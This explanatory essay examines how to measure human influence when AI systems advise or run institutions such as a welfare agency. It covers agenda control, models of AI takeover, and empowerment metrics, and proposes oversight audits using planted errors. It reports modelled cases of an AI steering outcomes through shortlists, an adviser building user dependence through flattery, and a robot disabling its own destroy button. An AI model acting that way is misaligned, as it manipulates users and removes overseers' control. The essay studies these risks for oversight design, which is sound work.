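Agenda control can settle an outcome even when every voter is human. Suppose the welfare agency's board has money left over at the end of the year and three ways to spend it. Its members rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Rent grants | Hostel beds | Debt advice |
| Ben | Hostel beds | Debt advice | Rent grants |
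| Chloe | Debt advice | Rent grants | Hostel beds |

An AI system draws up a shortlist of two options, and a board of Ana, Ben and Chloe chooses between them by majority. If the shortlist is grants and beds, Ana and Chloe vote for grants. If it is beds and advice, Ana and Ben vote for beds. If it is advice and grants, Ben and Chloe vote for advice. The system can bring about any of the three outcomes by choosing which option to leave out. It has no vote, and so no Banzhaf power, while each board member has a Banzhaf power of 0.5 on any shortlist.

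The system can choose the outcome without hiding an option, by setting the order of the votes. If the board votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, whichever option comes last will win, because a majority prefers grants to beds, beds to advice, and advice to grants. If Ben preferred grants to advice, grants would beat both alternatives in any order, and the system could defeat grants only by keeping them off the list.

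In the 2026 RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three routes, because people wouldn't know about the options a system had excluded. Counting who sits in each decisive coalition wouldn't detect it either, unless the count also covered the options that never reached the vote. Any two board members can decide between grants and beds, but no group of them can choose advice if it isn't on the list. An auditor would need to see which options the system discarded. The agency could also let any board member add an option, which would weaken the system's control over the result.

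Agenda control can exist without software. The EEC's Council could adopt a Commission proposal with 12 votes but needed unanimity to amend one. This rule gave the Commission considerable control over the text, since five governments that wanted a change couldn't make it without the sixth. It also let Luxembourg block any amendment alone, a power that its single vote on adoption did not give it.

### Whether the end state is permanent

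Moon and Boudreaux's model has a terminal state, which they define as "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices". The appeals panel reaches a local version of this state if the office keeps adding AI members that vote together. Each person's Banzhaf power is 0.25 with two AI members, 0.0625 with four, and zero with six. At that point the five people still attend and vote, but the AI bloc has six of the eleven votes, so it is the only minimal decisive coalition.

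Moon and Boudreaux describe the terminal state as a "point of irreversibility", but the formal definition doesn't imply that the state is irreversible. The manager who added the AI members to the appeals panel could remove them tomorrow. Arguably, the panel is not decisive for *all* choices, since it doesn't choose its own members. If one coalition decided everything, including who may decide, nobody outside it could regain a vote through the procedure. They might still regain one through a strike, a court order or an off switch, but whether those would work depends on facts about the institution that the coalition structure leaves out.

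The definition also covers some arrangements that nobody would call a loss of human agency to AI. If every public decision needed the unanimous agreement of the same five people, those five would be the only minimal coalition, yet each would have a veto. An absolute monarch would also fit the definition, though people have removed monarchs. These cases differ from rule by an AI system only in who or what makes up the coalition.

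In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three practical reasons why people might not recover from the end state. AI systems in control would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many decision-making structures would be costly and complex. All three are plausible, but the last two could apply long before the end state. An agency whose board is entirely human may already be unable to assess a claim without its AI system. That agency would be wrong to conclude from its board's all-human coalitions that it had plenty of time to change course.

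People can still have influence when AI systems are in control. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), another application of social choice theory, models a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that takes in people's preferences and produces a collective decision. An AI system that made every housing decision could be the only member of the only decisive coalition in RAND's sense, but residents would still have influence as long as its decisions changed with their preferences.

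Moon and Boudreaux make four recommendations:

- Researchers should develop *agency evaluations*, which would test whether an AI system reduces the number of humans in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes the options that people see. Existing evaluations test a system's capabilities, safety and alignment.
- Policymakers should consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure.
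- Organisations and governments should track the human share of decisive coalitions over the years, because no single change may look catastrophic.
- Organisations should assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and should maintain the expertise and institutions that this would take.

The participation thresholds would need careful wording. The mixed appeals panel would satisfy a rule that humans must hold most of the seats, and also a rule that every decisive coalition must include at least one human. A better rule would require at least three people in every decisive coalition, as on the original panel. Even that wouldn't help with the official who signs three hundred files a day. She is a decisive coalition of one, so she gets the highest possible score on the coalition metrics. Boudreaux's suggested warning signs are more relevant to her problem: how often people override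 a recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles.

### Whose preferences predict policy

Coalitions show what the members of an institution could do under its rules. Political scientists have studied whose wishes an institution follows in practice by comparing what people want with what the institution does. The best-known attempt, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), concluded that average citizens in the United States have "little or no independent influence" on government policy.

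It built on Gilens's earlier work, which Enns (2026) describes and re-analyses in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. Gilens collected opinion polls on 1,779 potential policies from 1981 to 2002. For each policy, he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income and checked whether it became law within four years. Policies with more support from any of these groups were more likely to be adopted. The relationship was weaker for the low-income group (an estimate of 0.31) than for the affluent group (0.49).

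Neither estimate shows influence, because the groups mostly wanted the same things. The preferences of middle-income and affluent Americans had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. If the government had listened only to the affluent, middle-income support would still have predicted policy very well. Middle-income Americans would then have been lucky in Barry's sense, a situation this literature calls "democracy by coincidence".

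Gilens tried to avoid the problem of overlapping preferences by looking only at policies on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. On those policies, outcomes seemed to follow the preferences of the affluent and to be almost unrelated to what anyone else wanted. The 2014 study instead used a statistical model to separate the effects of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups. This method attempts to apply Dahl's comparison to real governments by estimating how much the chance of a policy being adopted changes with one group's support when the others' preferences stay the same.

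Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) objected to the causal inference. According to a summary by the Institute for Free Speech, a US advocacy group, he showed that the test tended to greatly underestimate the influence of median-income citizens. He also found that when average citizens and elites disagreed, each side got its preferred outcome about equally often. According to Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016), *When do the Rich Win?* by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that the rich and the middle class agreed on more than 90% of policies, and that the rich won only slightly more often when the two groups disagreed.

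These counts are good evidence against the claim that the affluent nearly always get their way, but weaker evidence that average citizens have influence. If the government tossed a coin whenever the two groups disagreed about whether to adopt a policy, each group would win about half the time and neither would have any influence.

In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns argued that even on issues where the middle class and the affluent differ, policy ends up about where it would if policymakers represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. Enns's explanation was that the policies the middle class likes most also tend to be the ones the affluent like most, even when the levels of support differ. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that policy doesn't match middle-class preferences often enough to leave middle-income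 Americans satisfied. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns agreed with Gilens that both groups fairly often get the policies they favour and that such coincidental representation can still be worrying, but they disagreed about how common it is and what follows from it.

Enns's 2026 article goes further and argues that selecting policies with a preference gap can create the appearance that a group is being ignored. The cause is *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when someone combines the parts. Six hypothetical policies show how this can happen:

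| | Low-income support | Affluent support | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent keener | 20% | 40% | 26% |
| Affluent keener | 40% | 60% | 32% |
| Affluent keener | 60% | 80% | 38% |
| Low-income keener | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Low-income keener | 60% | 40% | 16% |
| Low-income keener | 80% | 60% | 22% |

Among the policies that the affluent like more, every extra 20 points of low-income support goes with a 6-point higher chance of adoption. The same is true among the policies that the low-income group likes more. But one line fitted to all six policies is flat for low-income support. For affluent support, it is steeper than in either half of the table, rising nearly 9 points for every 20. An analyst who looked only at the combined figures would conclude that the government responds to the affluent and ignores the poor.

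Enns found this sort of pattern in Gilens's data. He concluded that we cannot tell from these data whether policy responds more to one income group than to another, and he warned against treating a failure to find a difference as proof that the government responds to everyone. He also found that policy followed the preferences of the public as a whole, even after he accounted for the positions of business and mass-membership groups.

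The table still seems to show an advantage for the affluent. When 40% of the affluent support a policy, it has a 26% chance of adoption if they like it more than the poor do, but only 16% if the poor like it more. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised this with Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), saying that it sounded close to what people had generally taken from Gilens's work. Enns replied that this was a different kind of advantage from responsiveness, if it was an advantage at all. He thought it implausible that policymakers track the difference between two groups' support, and said that something else must explain the pattern. Gelman's challenge seems fair, though limited. Enns has undermined the claim that average citizens have no influence, but not the claim that they have less than the affluent.

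We can also learn little from the data about the influence of the very rich, because someone at the 90th percentile had a family income of only about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to a household of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. In addition, the polls cover only policies that somebody thought worth asking about. One commenter on Gelman's post suggested that no policy gets onto the agenda unless some of the richest 1% support it. A study that starts with polled proposals couldn't detect this even if it is true, just as a record of the welfare board's votes couldn't show that an option was missing.

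### Applying the test to an AI-run agency

A city could run a similar study of its housing agency. It would ask residents how much they support each proposed change to the rules, note what the AI system recommends, and record which changes the agency makes. If the agency simply follows the system, residents' wishes will predict its decisions only to the extent that they match the system's recommendations.

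That overlap could be large. Developers may have trained the system on people's preferences, and residents may have adopted the system's views after reading its explanations. If the correlation between residents' preferences and the system's were close to 0.94, the city would need very many decisions to separate their effects. It couldn't safely discard the cases where residents and the system roughly agree, for the reason Enns gives. A finding that residents' preferences had no separate effect would then be only weak evidence that residents were irrelevant.

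An experiment can better distinguish residents' influence from their agreement with the agency. Suppose residents submit several hundred petitions for changes to the rules. The city picks half of them at random to reach the agency before it decides, and holds back the rest until afterwards. If the agency makes the requested changes equally often in both halves, the petitions had no detectable effect. Agreement between residents and the agency can't explain a difference between the halves, because random selection makes agreement equally common in both on average.

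The number of decisions limits what either kind of study can detect. Gilens needed two decades of national polling to assemble his 1,779 policies, and a housing agency may change only a few rules a year. But the agency decides thousands of applications, so the city could learn much sooner whether appeals affect individual decisions than whether residents affect policy. In both kinds of study, some petitions should ask for options that the AI system never lists, because a test limited to the system's shortlist would miss agenda control.

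## Measuring one person's influence over an AI system

Voting measures can't show how much influence the official has lost to the system that advises her, because she signs each file alone. Research on robots and AI agents offers several measures for one person acting in an environment that something else partly controls. They all compare what would happen under different actions, as Dahl did, but they differ in whether they count the effects a person can have, the goals she can reach or the results she can be sure of.

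### Influence as information

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, looked for a goal that would benefit any animal or robot, whatever its body or surroundings. They noticed that quite different advantages give an agent more options. Money gives a person more opportunities, and social status gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates. They proposed to measure this as the amount of control an agent has over what it later perceives.

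They treated the path from actions to later perceptions as a communication channel. *Mutual information* is the amount that the later state tells an observer, on average, about which action the agent chose. *Empowerment* is the channel's capacity, which is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce:

empowerment = max I(actions; later states)

Empowerment is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An agent whose actions make no difference to the result has 0 bits of empowerment, an agent with two actions that reliably lead to different results has 1 bit, and an agent with four such actions has 2 bits.

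Suppose the AI system recommends refusing support to a family. If the official approves the recommendation, the refusal stands. If she rejects it, the family gets support with probability q, and otherwise the refusal goes out because the payments department has lost her correction. The capacity of the channel from her decision to the outcome is log₂(1 + q(1 − q)^((1−q)/q)). That is 1 bit when rejections always work (q = 1), about 0.32 bits when half of them work, about 0.05 bits when a tenth do, and zero when none do.

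Dahl's subtraction would give the official an influence of q, so capacity falls faster than his measure does. When q is 0.5, a family that receives support knows she rejected the recommendation, but a family that is refused can't tell whether she approved it or her rejection got lost. This uncertainty reduces the information her choice can carry.

Capacity describes what an official could do, even if she never does it. Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, explains that it considers only the potential flow of information. If her rejections always work but she never rejects anything, her capacity is still 1 bit. She transmits no information, because her approval is entirely predictable. If she rejected one file in fifty, she would transmit about 0.14 bits per file. If she decided every file by tossing a coin, she would transmit the full 1 bit per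 file without exercising any judgement.

Mutual information computed from an office's records can also mislead. If an official follows every recommendation, their signatures will match the outcomes whether or not the signatures affect them. Klyubin and colleagues point out that mutual information is symmetric and so can't show what caused what, whereas capacity assumes complete control over the actions.

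The result also depends on which later states count. Klyubin and colleagues used the agent's own perceptions, and they noted that a person could make a neuron fire without knowing it, though a neurosurgeon might see it happen. By their definition, an official who never learns what became of a family would have no empowerment, even if her rejections always led to the family being housed. The figures above use the family's situation instead, because it is more relevant to her influence over other people's lives.

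Even then, empowerment treats all distinguishable results alike. If the office disconnected the reject button but let the official choose among 128 layouts for the refusal letter, she would have 7 bits of empowerment over the letter, compared with 1 bit from a working reject button. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that there is no limit to how far such a comparison can go wrong. In one of its examples, an assistant can let a person flip seven switches that matter to none of her goals, or let her reach any of four goals she might have. Over three steps, the switches give her 9 bits of empowerment and the goals about 3.7. The paper is a preprint and reports that an AI model, Claude, carried out the derivations, but this example is simple to check. At each step she can flip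 one of seven switches or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 2⁹, which gives 9 bits.

### Influence as the ability to reach goals

A natural remedy is to account for what people might want. Alexander Turner and colleagues did this in 2021 with a measure called POWER, which they used to study whether AI systems tend to seek power. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes POWER as the value an agent could expect to get by acting as well as possible, averaged over a range of goals it might have. The average requires a *prior*, an assumption about how likely each goal is.

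In a simplified version for the official, she attaches a value to refusal and a value to support, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If her rejections always work, she can choose whichever outcome she values more, and the average result is 2/3. If they never work, she always gets refusal, and the average result is 1/2. In Barry's terms, the 2/3 consists of 1/2 from luck and 1/6 from decisiveness. Oberman makes the same objection in general. He argues that POWER mixes control with expected good fortune, so a person who receives large rewards has high POWER even if nothing she does matters. He also reports that critics of Turner's results think they depend too much on the prior.

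Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count how many goals a person could effectively reach. For each possible goal, they ask how likely she would be to attain it if she were pursuing it. They raise each probability to a power ζ, add up the results and take the logarithm:

individual power = log₂ Σ (chance of attaining each goal)^ζ

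A person who can choose any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. Setting the exponent ζ above 1 makes reliable options count for more. With the recommended value, ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, but a person with four goals that she could each reach half the time has 0 bits.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive almost the same formula from a list of axioms. Under one axiom, adding a goal that a person has no chance of reaching should leave her power unchanged. They also discount goals that take longer to attain. Both papers propose that AI systems should try to increase human power, so the formulas are meant to guide the design of AI systems as well as to measure power.

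The main difference between Heitzig and Potham's measure and empowerment is that theirs depends on how people actually behave. Their 2025 model of a person mixes habit with imperfect deliberation. Suppose the official can overturn any refusal, but she has three hundred files a day and signs nine out of ten unread, even when she is trying to get families housed. She would achieve the goal of support only a tenth of the time, so her individual power would be about 0.01 bits, though her empowerment would still be 1 bit. A colleague who reads every file and agrees with every recommendation would have 1 bit on both measures, because she could get support for a family if she wanted to.

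The same feature limits how many options are useful. Suppose the official picks the option she intends 88% of the time from a list of two, and makes more mistakes as the list gets longer. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, her power is greatest with about six options, whereas her empowerment would keep growing with every option added.

### Influence as what a person can secure

Oberman, of McGill University, argues that an AI system that only gives advice may not be safe over a long relationship, because people may stop using their freedom to ignore it. He accepts the common-sense view that this freedom makes such a system safe in a single exchange. His measure of a person's influence is the *guaranteed value*, the best result that she can secure by her own choices whatever the adviser says.

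He writes ε for the share of her behaviour that follows the advice, so she does what the message directs with probability ε and otherwise carries out her own plan. For any given set of wants, the guaranteed value is what she gets if she chooses the best plan and the adviser then sends the most damaging messages. Suppose the official would decide every file correctly on her own but follows the recommendation on 80% of files. The worst adviser would be wrong on all of those, so her guarantee is 20 correct decisions in every hundred.

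The loss can be larger when decisions have lasting consequences. Oberman gives an upper limit of ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight a person gives to each round relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, she is in effect looking about ten rounds ahead and can obtain at most 10 points. If she followed the advice only 5% of the time, the limit on her loss would be 5 points, half of that maximum. This is a worst case, in which a single bad recommendation may spoil every later round.

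Oberman treats a person's power as a family of guaranteed values, one for each set of wants she might have. Two situations often can't be ranked, because someone who is rich but housebound and someone who is poor but mobile can each do things the other can't. But he proves that increasing ε never raises any of the guarantees, as long as the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done anyway. That condition seems reasonable for a chatbot that can write any text.

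Suppose the adviser always recommends what the official would have chosen. All of her decisions are then correct, but her guarantee is still only 20 in every hundred, because she could not resist if the advice changed. Oberman presents this measure as a numerical version of non-domination, Pettit's condition that nobody should depend on another's goodwill. He also defines an index of actual disempowerment, which is the guarantee lost plus the damage already done, minus a credit for help received. The index is zero for the official in this example.

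### Where the measures disagree

The four measures give similar results when the only change is that rejections stop working. In the table, individual power is calculated with ζ = 2, and the guarantee is the official's chance of getting the outcome she wants if the system always recommends the opposite.

| Rejections that work | Empowerment | POWER | Individual power | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
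| All | 1 bit | 0.67 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Half | 0.32 bits | 0.58 | 0.32 bits | 0.5 |
| One in ten | 0.05 bits | 0.52 | 0.01 bits | 0.1 |
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

These measures can give different results when the buttons still work but something else changes. If the official stops reading her files, her empowerment stays the same, as does her POWER, which assumes that she acts as well as possible. Her individual power falls if the model of her behaviour includes her habit of signing files without reading them, and her guaranteed value falls because she now follows the advice more often.

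If someone swapped the labels on the official's approve and reject buttons without telling her, her empowerment would again be unaffected, although she would get the opposite of what she wanted on every file. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this. They define *goal revelation* as how much an observer can learn from the outcome about which goal a person was pursuing. In their example, goal revelation is 0.9 bits with both a working interface and a swapped one, but the person attains her goal 90% of the time with the working interface and never with the swapped one. The swap would show up in a measurement of the official's individual power, as long as she hadn't yet noticed it and adapted.

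Researchers disagree most about how to count a person's dependence on an AI system that helps her. Heitzig and Potham calculate her chance of attaining her goals given what the system will actually do, so its help counts towards her power. An official who could get any family housed by asking the system, but none without it, would score highly. Oberman calculates what a person could secure if the system's advice were as bad as possible, so the same dependence counts as a loss.

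This difference matters in practice if developers use the measure as a goal for AI. In one of Heitzig and Potham's simplified cases from 2026, a robot that tries to increase a person's power can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most parameter values, the robot disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently remove the power its help provides. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to use the buttons or gains too much from its help. By most definitions, a robot disabling its off switch for a person's own good would be a direct loss of control. In this model, that becomes more likely as people become more dependent. Heitzig and Potham say that discouraging dependence would take a further adjustment, such as making the system assume a small chance that it will later act at random or even minimise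 people's power.

For Oberman, empowerment has the opposite fault. It isn't tied to anything a person values, so a loss measured in bits doesn't show what she can no longer obtain. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested how much the choice of measure matters in 50,000 randomly generated situations, grouped into 1,000 environments of 50. They used each measure to find the best situation for the person in each environment. Empowerment and goal revelation gave the same result in 58% of environments, while goal revelation and a score based on individual power gave the same result in 42%. The test left out both irrelevant switches and swapped buttons, so these figures probably overstate how often the measures would agree elsewhere.

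Individual power seems the most useful of these measures for detecting a loss of relevance, because it distinguishes an official who has stopped exercising judgment from one who agrees with the system. A high score may depend entirely on the system continuing to behave well, so it should be read alongside the guaranteed value.

### How dependence can grow

Oberman's paper also models how a person's reliance on advice changes. In each round, some of the existing reliance fades and the adviser's message may add more:

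next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here δ is the share of reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly the message builds dependence. The factor 1 − ε slows growth as less independent behaviour remains. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0, a person who starts out ignoring the adviser follows it 10% of the time after one round, 19% after two and 27% after three. If δ is 0.05 instead, her reliance levels off at two thirds.

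The adviser's reward is the person's approval. In each round, it can just answer, which earns the most approval in that round and builds no reliance. Or it can send a slightly less useful but more flattering or engaging message, which lowers its approval by c in that round and raises the person's reliance. Oberman assumes that people who rely on an adviser second-guess it less and rate the same answer more highly, so each unit of reliance adds α to the approval the adviser receives in every later round.

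Building dependence is therefore an investment, and whether it pays depends on how much the adviser's reward takes the future into account. If γ is now the weight that the adviser gives to each round relative to the one before, the investment pays when

γ > c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

Below this threshold, the best policy is always to answer. Above it, if reliance doesn't fade, the best policy is to build dependence from the start and stop once too little independent behaviour remains to justify another such message. A more patient adviser stops later. With α = 1 and c = η = 0.1, it would stop once reliance reached a third if γ were 0.6, but only at about 99% if γ were 0.99.

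In Oberman's main example, a message that builds dependence lowers approval by 0.1 and raises reliance by 1% of the remaining distance to its maximum. Each full unit of reliance adds 1 to approval per round, reliance doesn't fade, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. If the relationship lasts 15 rounds, a message that builds dependence in round one adds 0.01 to approval in each of the 14 rounds that follow, for a discounted total of 0.097. This is less than the 0.1 lost, so the adviser does best to answer every time. In a 16-round relationship, the discounted total is 0.102, so the adviser does better by sending the message.

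The change at round 16 is abrupt but small. With these numbers, the adviser would send only one such message, and the person would end up following its advice 1% of the time. If the relationship had no fixed end, the same adviser would build dependence for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice about 47% of the time. A system that behaves well in short tests might therefore behave differently in long use, even with the same reward, but the example does not show that 16 rounds is a dangerous length for any real product.

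The model relies on several assumptions, most of which Oberman states himself:

- People either comply with advice or ignore it. They never use it to form a better plan of their own, as a driver might who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route.
- People's skill at acting alone doesn't decay. If it did, they would lose something even when their reliance stayed constant, and a break from the adviser wouldn't restore it.
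- Reliance depends on how strongly messages cultivate it and not on whether the advice is good.
- A single number describes reliance, though people may trust a system on one kind of task and not on another.
- What people want stays the same, so the model leaves out Lukes's third dimension of power.

Some of these assumptions exaggerate the danger and others understate it. An official who reads the system's reasons and sometimes thinks of a better solution has more influence than the model assumes, while one who is forgetting the housing rules has less. The model also assumes that the adviser finds the best long-run strategy for gaining approval. A system trained on ratings of single answers might never find that strategy, although flattery could raise those ratings too.

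An adviser that builds dependence doesn't disobey any orders, so the dependence isn't a direct loss of control. But if the adviser has learned to build dependence because it brings approval, the person's loss of influence isn't quite an accident either. Reliance can also grow without that incentive. Oberman gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she can't find the way by herself. A system that was merely accurate could make the official dependent in the same way.

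### What an office would need to observe

To estimate the official's empowerment, the welfare office needs to know how often rejections take effect, and it can't learn this from an official who never rejects anything. Somebody would have to submit test rejections, perhaps on fictitious applications, and follow each one through to the payment. If 50 out of 50 took effect, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. The office would also have to decide which outcome to track, such as what the letter says or whether the family keeps its home.

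Measuring an official's individual power requires a list of goals and a way to find out how often she would attain each one. The office could assign her a goal on test files, such as getting an applicant an emergency payment, and count how often she succeeded while handling her usual workload. The list should include goals that the system never offers as options. The length of the list affects the score, so the office could compare scores over time only if it kept the same list.

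Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a shortcut that uses ordinary records. They compare how often the outcome satisfies the person's goal with how often it would satisfy a goal by chance. If the official's only possible goals are support and refusal, chance is 50%. If she gets the outcome she wants on 90% of files, the outcomes carry at least 0.53 bits of information about what she wanted. They recommend this measurement for monitoring a system but not for training it, because training on the measurement could reward the system for distorting it.

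The office would still need to record what the official wanted before she saw the recommendation. The formula also assumes that she wants each outcome equally often. If she wanted refusal on 98% of files and the system refused everyone, she would get what she wanted 98% of the time without any influence, yet the formula would give 0.86 bits. The office could avoid this error by sampling equal numbers of files on which she wanted support and files on which she wanted refusal.

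To estimate her guaranteed value, the office must find out how often she follows advice that differs from her own judgment. Suppose she first judges 1,000 files without seeing the recommendations and disagrees with the system on 40 of them. Later, after seeing the recommendations, she signs 32 of those 40 as the system advises. She has now agreed with the system on 99.2% of all files, but that figure includes the 960 on which she had already reached the same decision. The 32 out of 40 suggest that ε is about 0.8. However, the system may have persuaded her with good reasons, so the office should also include test files on which the recommendation is plainly wrong.

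Repeating the test would show how her reliance changes. If ε rose from 0.20 to 0.28 over a month of use with no fading, η would be 0.1 per month, because she lost a tenth of her remaining independence. If ε then fell to 0.21 after a month away from the system, δ would be 0.25 per month. To find out whether an adviser would gain from greater reliance, the office would also need to know whether officials who rely on it more rate the same answer higher, and whether its developers train it on those ratings over long periods of use.

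All of these comparisons need a record of how well she decides without help. Oberman measures losses against what the person could do when the system arrived, and he acknowledges that this ability may decline with disuse. An office that tests its officials only after several years of using the system might find that they do no worse with it than without it, because they can no longer do the work alone. The office would have to test them before it installed the system, or compare them with officials in a similar city that had not yet adopted one.

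## When human approval becomes a formality

Few offices run tests like these. Most can show only that an official signed each decision and how often she overruled the system. Those records may satisfy a rule requiring human approval, but they don't show whether the approval makes any difference. Researchers who study human oversight of AI have tried to work out what else is needed for it to do so.

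### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
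- *Self-control*: she can choose any of the actions open to her and follow through.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to do the job properly.

The welfare official could fail any of these while keeping all her formal authority. She lacks causal power over evictions if her corrections always arrive too late, and over everything if the reject button isn't connected. Sterz and colleagues call such choices *pseudo-options*, and distinguish them from real but unattractive options, such as halting a production line for no reason.

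An official who has to file a report whenever she rejects a recommendation can still reject it. But Sterz and colleagues suggest that she may let it stand because she doubts she could justify overriding it. They don't test this. If they are right, a reporting rule that managers introduced to make officials accountable could make them approve refusals they have doubts about.

Epistemic access depends partly on time. If the official reviews 300 files in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each, which may not be enough to notice that a payslip is missing. The recommendation can also narrow what she notices. A judge who has just seen a high risk score tends to pick out the facts that fit it, and the official may read a file marked "refuse" in the same way. The office could withhold the recommendation until she has formed her own view. This seems to reduce the problem somewhat, though people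 are less willing to accept systems that make them think first.

Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive. If a job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, Sterz and colleagues consider the oversight ineffective. A related problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking for information and weighing it oneself. This is especially likely when a system usually works well, because it is then reasonable to focus on other things. If nothing goes wrong for months, the official may become careless without intending to. Making a system more accurate can therefore make the official less likely to catch its remaining errors.

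An official may also stop wanting to find errors, perhaps because her manager rewards her for clearing files quickly or because the work is tedious. In four workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often checked every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses, or picking tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Picking enjoyable tests may keep a person interested, but there is no reason to expect the errors to be in those tests. The workshops explored how people experience such work, so they are weak evidence about how many errors people catch.

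Sterz and colleagues also argue that someone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. By that standard, an official who lacks any one of these isn't responsible for a wrongful refusal, even though she signed it. People in such roles seem to feel this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. An agency that wants officials to take responsibility for their decisions has to give them a meaningful choice.

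### Oversight by more than one person

An official who reviews one file at a time may be unable to see a problem, however carefully she reads. If the system refuses people with irregular earnings too often, each refusal might still look reasonable, and the pattern would appear only when somebody compared several hundred of them.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight as the work of a whole organisation. Its framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. In *real-time oversight*, a person corrects individual outputs. In *systemic oversight*, somebody studies results over days or weeks and has the system redesigned or retrained. In *compliance oversight*, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties.

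At each of these levels, overseers have to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. To monitor it, they must have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and a course of action that is feasible in the time they have. When the seminar's participants applied the framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers, they found that responsibility could fall between the two.

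The official's signature could be a formality even in an office with good oversight, if an analyst spots bad patterns and can get them fixed. Human influence would then have moved from the official to the analyst. But an agency can't assume this has happened just because it has an analyst.

Gaube and colleagues assess the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An agency can at least try to measure this. But if the system were nearly flawless, even an excellent official would prevent almost no harm. Sterz and colleagues' conditions seem more useful for judging whether she still has influence, because they concern what she could do if the system were wrong.

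### What a low override rate can mean

From 2014, job centres in Poland used a computer score to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

That figure alone doesn't show that the clerks had stopped checking. If the score was nearly always right, careful clerks would rarely have changed it. A high override rate wouldn't prove careful checking either, because officials might be rejecting good recommendations at random. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed jobs sometimes override a system just to feel needed.

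An agency can tell these situations apart by planting known errors among the files. Suppose two cities each process 6,000 real applications in a month. In both, officials override 54 recommendations, and a later review finds every override correct. Each city also mixes in 100 fictitious applications on which the recommendation is wrong.

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Real applications | 6,000 | 6,000 |
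| Correct overrides | 54 | 54 |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Planted errors caught | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Estimated real errors | 60 | 540 |
| Estimated real errors missed | 6 | 486 |

Dividing the correct overrides by the share of planted errors that officials caught gives an estimate of the number of real errors. By this estimate, City A's officials are checking an excellent system, while City B's are approving nearly 500 wrong decisions a month. The estimates are rough because each relies on only a small number of planted files. With 100 planted files, City B's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%, which would put its real errors between roughly 300 and 1,100, but the two cities would still clearly be very different.

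The catch rate can mislead if officials reject many sound recommendations, since an official who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The agency should also measure how often officials overturn recommendations it knows to be right, and subtract that rate from the catch rate. An official who rejects a random tenth of her files would catch about 10% of the planted errors and overturn about 10% of the sound recommendations, for a score of about zero. This is the same subtraction Dahl used, but here it measures how much the official's decision depends on whether the recommendation is right.

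The planted errors also need to resemble the real ones. If they are much easier to spot, the agency will overestimate how well its officials catch real errors. The officials must not be able to tell which files are fictitious, and the agency still has to check separately that rejections take effect.

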